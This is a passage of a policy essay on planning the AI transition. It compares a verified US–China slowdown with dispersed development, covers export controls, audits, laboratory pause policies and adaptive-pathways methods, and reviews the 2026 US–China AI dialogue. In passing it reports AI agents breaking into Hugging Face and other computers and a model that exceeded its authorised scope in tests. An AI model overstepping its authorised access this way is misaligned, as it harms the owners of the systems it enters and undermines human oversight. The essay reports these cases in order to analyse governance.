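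The table omits political will because nobody can schedule it. It might appear suddenly after a serious accident and fade within months. Governments should therefore begin the slow work before either leader wants an agreement, as with MIRI's Off Switch.

This timetable may be too slow. If AI research is largely automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deliberate slowdown, an agreement in 2029 would probably miss the most dangerous period. To finish by the end of 2027, the 30 months of work would have had to start in June 2025. Planners would therefore have to shorten the longest chain or accept a weaker target. They might settle for a temporary pause, which inspectors would check through visits and electricity use, and build the better system while it lasts. Inspectors would be less sure of catching a violation, so the pause would suit two badly frightened governments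 better than two uneasy ones.

### Many developers with strong defences

The case for dispersed development depends on defences keeping up with attacks, so a checkable target has to cover both. Suppose the target for the end of 2029 is that:

- at least six developers in three or more countries are within six months of the most capable system;
- no company or government controls more than a quarter of the world's AI chips;
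- hospitals, banks and power companies repair newly discovered critical software faults within three days;
- health agencies can detect an unfamiliar virus in any large city within a week.

These thresholds are invented too, and someone who feared tyranny more than terrorism might choose a lower limit on chips and weaker tests of defence.

Before this target can be met, new companies must be able to buy chips and raise money, and defenders must be able to use the best systems early. Hospitals need staff or software to install the repairs, and laboratories must be collecting samples in every large city. Somebody must also count the chips to check the limit on ownership, so this target needs some kind of register, as the slowdown does. That may surprise people who favour dispersal because they dislike central oversight.

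The physical work takes longest. If the network for detecting viruses needed 30 months, governments would have to start on it by the end of June 2027. The decision on a rule for releasing model weights comes sooner. The rule has to exist before the next dangerous model does, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders need nine months with a new model to find and repair the faults it can exploit, and that an open-weight model of similar ability usually follows after six months. Attackers would then have three months to exploit the unrepaired faults. To close that gap, developers could wait three months longer before releasing the weights, or defenders could get access three months earlier. A rule based on how many important systems had been repaired would be better than a fixed delay, because it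 would reward faster repairs. It would also need a final date or an appeal process, because otherwise a slow hospital administration could delay publication indefinitely.

### What the two targets require now

Supporters of the two targets would agree about more than their slogans suggest:

| Decision | For a verified slowdown | For many developers with strong defences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
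| Chip export controls | Sell to buyers who register their chips; hold back some supply to offer in exchange for inspections | Let companies in many countries buy; block likely attackers | Partial |
| Independent audits | Include models used only inside the company; produce findings that the other country can trust | Test for dangerous abilities at a price small developers can afford | Mostly agree |
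| Open-weight release | Forbid it near the agreed limit | Allow it once defenders have had time to prepare | Conflict |
| Security | Stop thieves from continuing the work in secret | Stop thieves from getting a model before defenders do | Agree |

Delaney and colleagues found that better security helps almost every plan. The conflict between plans over open weights is harder to avoid. If open weights were allowed under a slowdown, a hidden project could download a model just below the limit and build on it instead of starting from scratch. Under dispersal, refusing to release such models would leave everyone dependent on the few companies that had them.

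The cost of audits could also divide the two groups. A hypothetical $4 million audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $20 million. Supporters of a slowdown might accept a rule that drove small companies out, since inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Supporters of dispersal would want the government to pay, or would exempt companies whose systems were well behind the most capable ones.

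A single export control can affect the two targets differently. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule, effective three days later, requiring licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, and China threatened countermeasures.

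For a slowdown, the licences could provide a useful record of where chips go, but the exemption would leave large gaps in it unless American companies reported their chips some other way. The exemption is a bigger problem for dispersed development, because it makes building data centres in Malaysia or Brazil easier for American cloud companies than for local ones. The rule fits a national lead much better than either of these targets.

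China's response to earlier controls also matters. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy, because China was trying to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, Western sales records will provide less information about Chinese computing power, and monitoring equipment will have to work on chips that American engineers have never examined. Both would make a verified slowdown harder. A government that wanted one would have to weigh these difficulties against the time the controls gained.

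### The US–China dialogue

At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Five days after the talks, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day.

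*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of their dialogue, which are almost identical except for the name used for the technology. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, including systems far weaker than superintelligence. In both, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. An observer could check whether the meetings took place and the channel worked, but neither announcement includes a condition of the world that the two governments want to bring about.

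Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* worked backward from a functioning channel to the steps it would require, as in backcasting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. The channel could stay useful during tense periods, but he thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

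The experts differed on what should trigger a call. Triolo suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A similar break-in at a Chinese company would meet Triolo's test immediately, but might not meet Chan's until much later, if at all. A low threshold gives officials earlier warning but also produces more false alarms.

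By Triolo's reasoning, the first decision belongs to each country's regulators. Some influential Chinese experts would support this. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where they responded to essays urging more caution, published on 30 November by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, rejected a general slowdown but suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

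These are advisers' views, and the Chinese government may decide differently. But compulsory reporting would help with either target discussed above, and even the firmest opponents of a slowdown can accept reporting.

The follow-up in November added less than officials had hoped. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a real step toward a slowdown, since two countries can't enforce a limit on capability if they measure it differently. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, the main AI result Bessent reported was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

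VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. To make it checkable, officials would have to define a major operation, decide what counts as involvement, and find evidence they could show each other without revealing military secrets. If an officer spent ten seconds approving each of 300 targets chosen by an AI system, a human would have been involved in every decision, but it would be hard to say that the officer made any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defined which decisions must stay with people.

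The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue takes place within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives AI officials a regular meeting and the attention of senior ministers, but it also exposes them to quarrels over tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

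Outside these talks, the American government has come closer to naming a target. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said he opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Together with the new chip rule, these statements amount to a policy of keeping a national lead, with a hotline to make the competition less dangerous. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

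So neither government is pursuing a verified slowdown, and nothing agreed by November would start the longest sequence of steps in the timetable. The alert channel is still worth having because it could prevent a war under almost any arrangement that leaves two rival powers with advanced AI.

### Laws and voluntary accords

Domestic rules can establish some of the earlier conditions without an international agreement. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's stated aims are to improve the European market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A law can serve these aims indefinitely,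 and they don't describe a state that Europe is trying to reach by some date.

The Commission's powers would still help with both targets. Under a slowdown, it could check models sold in Europe against the limit and share what it learned about testing. Under dispersed development, it could hold back a model until defenders had repaired the worst faults. But a European regulator has less influence over a system that a company uses only inside its American offices, which is where automated AI research would probably begin.

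State legislation has similar limits. A measure such as Illinois's SB 315 can affect companies under the state's jurisdiction and give other legislatures something to copy, but it can't bind a Chinese laboratory. It would mainly help a slowdown by creating reporting duties and auditors that a national law could later take over.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described promises on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

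Audits whose results go only to the company suit a world of competing, lightly regulated companies better than they suit any other arrangement. They could still train auditors and get companies used to letting them in. Before two countries could rely on such audits, the auditors would need to report to someone outside the company, and Chinese officials would need a reason to believe the reports.

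Some American politicians do have a target. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which is close to MIRI's Halt. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Many different states of the world would avoid a handover, so Ansari's aim is much more specific than Wang's, but an American ban would achieve it only if other countries stopped too.

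### What the laboratories decided

Anthropic revised its main safety policy in February 2026. The old version included an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A sensible argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its position to a careless one. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a large lead doesn't apply in a close race, when companies have the least time to check their systems. The policy suits a strategy of staying ahead and using the lead for safety. For a verified slowdown, a promise to pause whenever the main competitors verifiably did the same would be more useful, because it would give each company a reason to want the others inspected.

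"Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from employees of AI companies, called on governments to pace frontier development. Amodei used the phrase again in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, summarised his three steps as independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

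Someone planning backward from a supervised slowdown would recommend this order. One company can admit evaluators alone, coordination requires several companies, and only governments can make a limit apply everywhere. Evaluators who already know the laboratories could later help check an agreement. But "pacing" describes a direction, and two people can support it while wanting very different states of the world until somebody specifies how fast is too fast and what would allow development to speed up again.

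Both companies also stopped some of their own work. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models for two weeks in August, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

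These pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own systems had broken into other people's computers. The companies paused to fix particular problems, and the pauses don't serve any one target. They show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, but they can't show whether a rival would have believed that it had stopped. For a slowdown, whether a rival believes the pause matters more than whether the pause is sincere.

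OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release protects the public from a model that exceeds its instructions, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research. Supporters of a slowdown would care most about that internal use, because a model can speed up AI research without being released. Supporters of dispersed development worry that a company with much better AI than everyone else may gain power that nobody can check. Both groups would want an auditor to examine internal use as well as releases.

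### The AI deployment problem

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser used the phrase "AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to building their own. Karnofsky imagined a laboratory that is more than 95% confident that three months of affordable scaling would produce a "virtual scientist", able to automate research and quickly develop extremely advanced technologies. The laboratory would need at least another year to be confident of aligning it, and has little idea whether its competitors are close to building something similar. Its leaders could build the system and hope for the best, approach the other laboratories, or ask the government for help.

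A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if the laboratory builds now, and *s* the chance if it takes the extra year. Let *q* be the chance that a rival builds such a system during that year, and *t* the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe. Waiting is safer when:

*q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *s* < *r*

Suppose *r* is 30%, *s* is 5% and *t* is 40% (all invented). Waiting is then safer unless the chance of a rival getting there first is above about 71%. If the rival is as dangerous as the laboratory would be today, so that *t* is also 30%, waiting is safer at any value of *q* below 100%. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the rival being more dangerous, or on the laboratory caring strongly about who gains power from a system that works. People who run a laboratory are poorly placed to judge either point. If the leaders of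 two laboratories each think the other is reckless, both may rush, which would make each right to expect the other to build soon.

The model leaves out what happens after the first system is built. If building first wouldn't stop the rival from building a system too, the laboratory would add its risk to the rival's, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

To persuade the other laboratories of the danger, the laboratory would have to show them some evidence that three months of scaling would work, which might start the race it wants to prevent. In the example, if the conversation raised *q* from 50% to 80%, the risk from waiting would rise from 22.5% to 33%, which is worse than building immediately. The companies should therefore agree on what they will disclose, and to whom, before any of them has such a result. An evaluator working inside several laboratories could limit what it tells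 each one to whether a competitor is within a year of the same point. The AI intermediaries that Forethought suggests for arms control might do the same.

A target would help a laboratory decide what to ask of a government, and help the government decide how to respond. If the two countries had agreed on a supervised slowdown, the laboratory could report that it was near the limit, and the government would apply existing rules. If the aim were dispersed development, the laboratory might ask for help giving defenders early access, and would try not to become the only organisation with a virtual scientist. With no target, an official who received the call would have to invent a policy within three months, and would probably be tempted to take control of the system.

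Karnofsky suggested working through many such scenarios and looking for actions that were useful in most of them. When he tried this, he kept finding that laboratories needed to protect their models from theft, which he thought was extremely important and extremely difficult. He also favoured coordination mechanisms designed for specific purposes, and rules for judging when research was too dangerous to publish or sell. In 2022 he knew of no plausible general proposal for what a laboratory should do if it was close to transformative AI.

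Anthropic partly answered the question in its February policy, which makes the company's willingness to wait depend on its lead. But the laboratory in Karnofsky's example doesn't know whether it has a lead. A policy for that case would also have to cover how the company would find out and what it would do if it couldn't.

### Whether incentives decide everything

A sceptic could say that none of this planning matters, because companies pursue revenue and governments pursue power. On this view, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge because its competitors hadn't made one, China is building its own chips because it doesn't want to depend on America's, and both would have happened even if nobody had written about target states.

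Bessent took the opposite view in September, saying that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, as Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported. He was right about responsibility, but his point about slowing down is incomplete. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, in customers and staff, while everyone shares the benefit. If a government expects companies to do this regularly but doesn't change what they stand to lose, it will usually be disappointed.

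The best reply to the sceptic is that people can change incentives, and a target helps them see which ones to change. Suppose a company expects to gain 5% of its annual revenue (an invented figure) by releasing a model three months early without an audit. A maximum fine of 3% of revenue wouldn't deter the company, even if it were certain to be caught. A regulator that could keep the model off the market until the audit was finished would remove the gain. Someone who knew the target required audits would therefore care more about the European Commission's power to restrict models than about the size of its fines.

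Employees are another source of pressure. Forethought argues that researchers at AI companies often care more about the public good than their leaders do, and that companies can't easily replace them. It proposes a coalition whose members would promise to act together if a company crossed minimal limits, for example by refusing to work on a government project unless its AI would reject blatant attempts to seize power. Individual pledges might keep the arrangement within competition law. Forethought expects these researchers to lose most of their influence once AI research is fully automated, which makes organising them an urgent decision in a backcast. The July letter shows that some employees are willing to speak together, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job.

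Incentives also sometimes leave governments room to choose. A government that wants to stay ahead still doesn't want a rival's runaway agents to shut down its hospitals, and its rival feels the same way. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to the Straits Times in Shenzhen, thought the two countries might begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. In AI, the alert channel is a relatively easy first step that can serve the same purpose.

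The sceptic is right about plans that need a company or country to act against its own interests for years with nothing to make that worthwhile. The sceptic also has a good point about easy first steps, because two countries could keep a hotline open for decades while racing the whole time. Supporters of a slowdown can guard against this by checking whether each new agreement would speed up whichever condition on their list is likely to be met last. Sharing test methods might help a little with the limit. A joint trial of monitoring equipment at one data centre on each side would help much more, and neither country would have to slow down to take part.

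## When to change the target

Any target chosen now will depend on guesses about how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is and what rivals will accept. Some of those guesses will be wrong. If supporters wait until the mistakes become clear to discuss changing the target, they will be arguing in a hurry, and those who have built careers on it will be reluctant to drop it. Planners in other fields have tried to settle part of the argument in advance.

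### How the Dutch plan for a rising sea

Dutch engineers have to build for the next century without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan for this. Planners first define success in terms they can measure. They then work out the conditions under which each policy would no longer succeed, called its adaptation tipping point. The policy's sell-by date is the time when those conditions arrive. Since nobody knows how quickly the climate will change, planners give this date as a range, such as 40 to 60 years.

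They draw the results like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends where the policy stops working, and transfer stations mark where people can switch to another. The plan also lists signposts (things to monitor) and triggers (the values at which a prepared action begins).

The paper applies this to the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The existing policy would probably be good enough for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would work until the 2050s, and raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100 but cost far more. The larger rise won't be needed before 2080, so the plan only keeps it possible by regulating building outside the dikes. People who trust the state, trust markets or put nature first would prefer different routes across the map, but all three groups could start by using water more efficiently.

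This illustration relied on many simplifying assumptions, and on expert judgement for some of the dates. In newer model results, the existing policy would last about 50 years instead of 30 if the country accepted a water shortage once a decade. That is a good reason to tie a switch to a condition rather than a date.

### Three signs for the AI transition

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures for AI. The report advises departments to ask how they would know which future they were moving toward and what they would have to measure, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, recommends the Dutch method itself for AI governance.

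A simple version might look like this, with invented triggers:

| Present path | Sign to watch | Trigger | Prepared switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies under light regulation | How much AI speeds up AI research | Outside evaluators report a threefold speed-up twice in a row | Leading companies pause training of more capable systems while governments negotiate a slowdown |
| Many developers, with open model weights | Whether defenders repair faults before an open model can exploit them | Repairs come too late for two new models in a row | Developers hold back weights until important systems are safe |
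| One country in the lead | Whether inspectors can detect cheating | In a joint trial, they catch nine of ten staged violations | The leader offers its rival a slowdown that both supervise |

In the last row, a better path has become available even though the present one hasn't failed. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an opportunity tipping point. The map should also leave out transfers that people probably couldn't make, such as the move from a moratorium to a race, which Convergence Analysis considers infeasible.

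The trigger in the top row may be met soon, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic already has a speed-up of 1.7 times. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence for that figure, so a government that wanted to use this trigger would first have to secure access for evaluators at every leading company.

Some signs are also much noisier than others. Water managers find it harder to detect a trend in floods than in sea level, because peak river flows vary greatly from year to year while sea level changes gradually. AI incidents are more like floods, so one dramatic break-in is weak evidence of a trend. Suppose a measurement has a 5% chance each month of crossing its trigger by mistake. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. Requiring two crossings in a row before changing the target cuts that chance to about 5% if the errors are independent, but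 it also delays a real alarm by a month.

The method is weaker for AI than for water management because rivals, unlike the sea, can react to the plan. A rival that knows a slowdown will end if 5% of chips go missing can hide 4%. People may also argue about whether a trigger has been reached. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that disputes over thresholds can block action, as they have in climate negotiations. Governments should therefore agree beforehand on who will decide whether a trigger has been reached, and keep some of their checks secret.

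### Fallbacks that take a long time to build

Switching to a fallback only works if the fallback is ready. Suppose one takes 18 months to build and a government may need it in 24, so work must start within six months. If the government could need it in 12 months, work should have started six months ago.

Starting late is still worthwhile, because further delay would leave the government exposed for longer. On the same figures, if work starts today, the fallback will be ready in month 18, and a need that arises in month 12 will leave the government exposed for six months. If it waits another six months to start, it will be exposed for 12. While exposed, it will need something cruder, such as a temporary pause with weaker checks.

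The same arithmetic determines which signs are useful. A sign that gives eight months' warning is early enough for a fallback that takes eight months, but ten months too late for one that takes 18. For the longer fallback, a government can either start before it sees any sign or do some of the work in advance. If design and testing take 12 of the 18 months, doing them now means that six months' warning will be enough. The government may never need the result, so it should treat the cost as insurance.

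Large public works can take far longer than this. The dikes and barriers that the Dutch began after the 1953 flood took about half a century to complete, according to Climate Change Post, a website on adaptation. Institutions are quicker to build, but Winter and Bullock estimate in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They think a government that starts preparing only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

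They would spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That is fair for money, but skilled people are scarcer. Very few work on verification technology, for example, and those who build one fallback aren't available for another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready in time, and recommends starting immediately with the quickest ones.

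To find out what governments lack, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, from a list of 65, against severe scenarios involving AI. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government couldn't use the capability in time without preparing it first. Existing institutions looked better placed to deal with biological and cyber attacks than with loss of control or a seizure of power. The team made the ratings itself, at most two for each capability, and considers the results tentative. Cautious and bold decision rules mostly ranked the same capabilities highest. If a larger study agreed, a government could start preparing before it had settled how much risk to accept.

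### Drexler's pivot

Some fallbacks are politically impossible today. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that people should plan for one of them anyway.

Drexler expects AI to bring "hypercapability", the ability to design and build complex systems very quickly and on a huge scale. A country racing for dominance can't know what weapons its rivals will have by then, or how a war would go with AI on both sides. He thinks this uncertainty will last and will put growing pressure on governments to look for an alternative to the race. Hypercapability would also help provide one. Countries could deploy defences in enormous numbers and verify what others had deployed, so none would have to defeat the others to be safe. With so much new wealth, a secure share would be worth more than a gamble on winning everything.

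Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to change policy now, so he wants plans to be ready for a pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis". Researchers would study how AI could help build defences and verification systems faster, and how countries might come to see their interests differently. Others would hold unofficial talks about the possibilities with influential analysts in rival countries. In his scenario, mounting uncertainty later forces leaders to reconsider, and detailed proposals are already available. The rivals then change their forces in step, verifying each other's changes as they go.

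This precaution takes little effort, and no government has to approve it. Its weakest assumption is that uncertainty will push leaders toward cooperation. Uncertainty could just as easily make them race harder, especially if each believes it is slightly ahead. Drexler himself notes that a country confident of winning might provoke a pre-emptive strike.

The pivot also needs a period in which AI is good enough to build defences quickly but hasn't yet caused the crisis, and that period could be very short. AI might cut the engineering time from 18 months to three, but it would do less to speed up legislation or to persuade generals to trust equipment they had never used. So the written plans are worth having, but some of the equipment should also exist before the pivot.

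### When a number takes the target's place

The way people pursue a target can cause some failures even while everything seems to be going well. A checkable target needs numbers, and people who have to meet a number may lose sight of its purpose. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, using cost as a proxy for danger. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is rough, because the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model, but a law with that threshold could have missed some of the systems it was meant to cover.

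A slowdown that limits the computation used in training could fail in the same way. Developers might obey the limit and still build more capable systems by improving their algorithms or using more computation when the systems run. The warning sign would be rising scores on independent tests of ability while training runs stayed under the limit.

Removing the numbers would not help. Haasnoot and colleagues found that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy is working. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, since amending a statute can take many months. That shifts power from legislators to officials and takes away a guarantee that small companies value. SB 1047 probably included the cost threshold to reassure start-ups.

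### When temporary powers stay

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and ministers to ban people from Great Britain. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for more than 25 years. In 2000, two years after the peace agreement in Northern Ireland, it passed a permanent Terrorism Act that covered terrorism of every kind. The power to ban people had lapsed by then, but police could still hold suspects for up to seven days, now with a judge's approval.

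Each renewal was easy to defend, because the violence continued for most of that time. But the case shows that an expiry date alone is weak protection, which matters for MacAskill and Assadi's suggestion that AI treaties should lapse unless countries reauthorise them. Warning signs include renewals that pass with little debate, a purpose that changes while the power remains, and officials who can't say what would allow the power to end. A halt to AI development with no published exit conditions would show the last sign from the start.

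Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this kind of reason. They cite a dispute in which they say the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. A stronger safeguard than an expiry date would be to require approval from a body that doesn't hold the power, and to narrow the power at each renewal unless that body finds new evidence of danger.

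### When the premises have failed

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. Planners who focused on it did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, which Mengesha and colleagues blame for the ineffective response to COVID-19. Laws can also remain in force after the assumptions behind them stop being true. In 1992 the United States passed an act to regulate home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

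Planners using the Dutch method make corrections when a policy drifts off course, but they reassess the whole plan when an assumption critical to its success has clearly failed. They can do this only if someone has written the assumptions down. A government pursuing a national lead might record that it expects its rival to be at least a year behind, that its laboratories can protect their models from theft, and that a lead will give it time for safety work. If the rival then released an equally capable model, the government would have to justify its target again from scratch.

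Without such a record, the failure can still be recognized when supporters replace each reason that fails with a new one and never change their conclusion. The new reasons may be good, so a fair test is whether anyone starting from nothing would choose the target today. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI policies as provisional and building in ways to revise or reverse them, so that changes are routine and nobody has to lose face.

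### When the target changes too often

The timetable for a verified slowdown needed 30 months of sequential work. If governments had a 10% chance of abandoning the target each year, it would have about a 77% chance of lasting that long. At 30% a year, the chance would fall to about 41%. Companies and allies can make the same estimate, and those that expect a change will put off hiring inspectors or registering chips. Signs of this problem are partners who agree to everything but don't spend any money on it, and a series of plans that each end before their first deadline. Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional promise to pause has probably made it harder for others to plan around voluntary pledges.

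Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers on climate plans designed to change with conditions and found that governments had fully carried out few of the plans. Decision-makers didn't want to create uncertainty for developers, and most planning rules assume a fixed plan. American courts rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies had not specified how they would meet their legal duties. Only 18 of the papers identified indicators to monitor, and only 13 set values that would trigger a change of plan.

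People who live with a flexible plan may not want the flexibility. Along the Hutt River in New Zealand, a flood plan allowed decisions to be spread over many years. Residents asked the authorities to start moving people away from the river soon, because the money was available and might not be later. Acting early would also spare the people affected years of uncertainty. Supporters of an AI slowdown could make a similar case for acting early if two leaders both happened to want an agreement.

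### Commitment or flexibility

Commitment is valuable mainly because of what it leads other people to do. A small model with invented scores shows how this trades off against the freedom to leave:

| Policy | If the premises hold | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | 10 | −4 |
| Free to leave at any time | 6 | 0 |
| Committed, with published exit conditions | 9 | −1 |

A government that commits firmly to a target gets its partners' full effort, but everyone is stuck with the target if its premises fail. If the government keeps complete freedom to leave, its partners hold back. If it publishes its exit conditions, partners still give most of their effort because they know what would end the arrangement. With these scores, a firm commitment is best if the premises have more than a 75% chance of holding, complete freedom is best if they have less than a 25% chance, and published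 exit conditions are best in between. Few people could honestly claim 75% confidence in every premise of a target for the AI transition, so published exit conditions will usually be the right choice.

A conditional commitment loses much of its advantage if a government can interpret the conditions to suit itself, because partners will then treat that government as free to leave. Governments can bind themselves quite firmly to inspections, shared evidence and a period of notice before leaving, because these would be useful under many targets. They should be slower to commit to a particular limit on capability or a particular country's lead.

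The Dutch flood programme has long-term funding and a legal basis, and the government reviews it every six years. Six years is much too long for AI, because a single study in 2026 substantially changed some forecasts. But monthly reviews would invite opponents to reopen the argument each time. Two reviews a year, with changes in between only when a trigger is reached, might be a reasonable start. A switch that takes 18 months to prepare would then face three reviews before it was ready, and at each one someone would be tempted to cancel it to save money.
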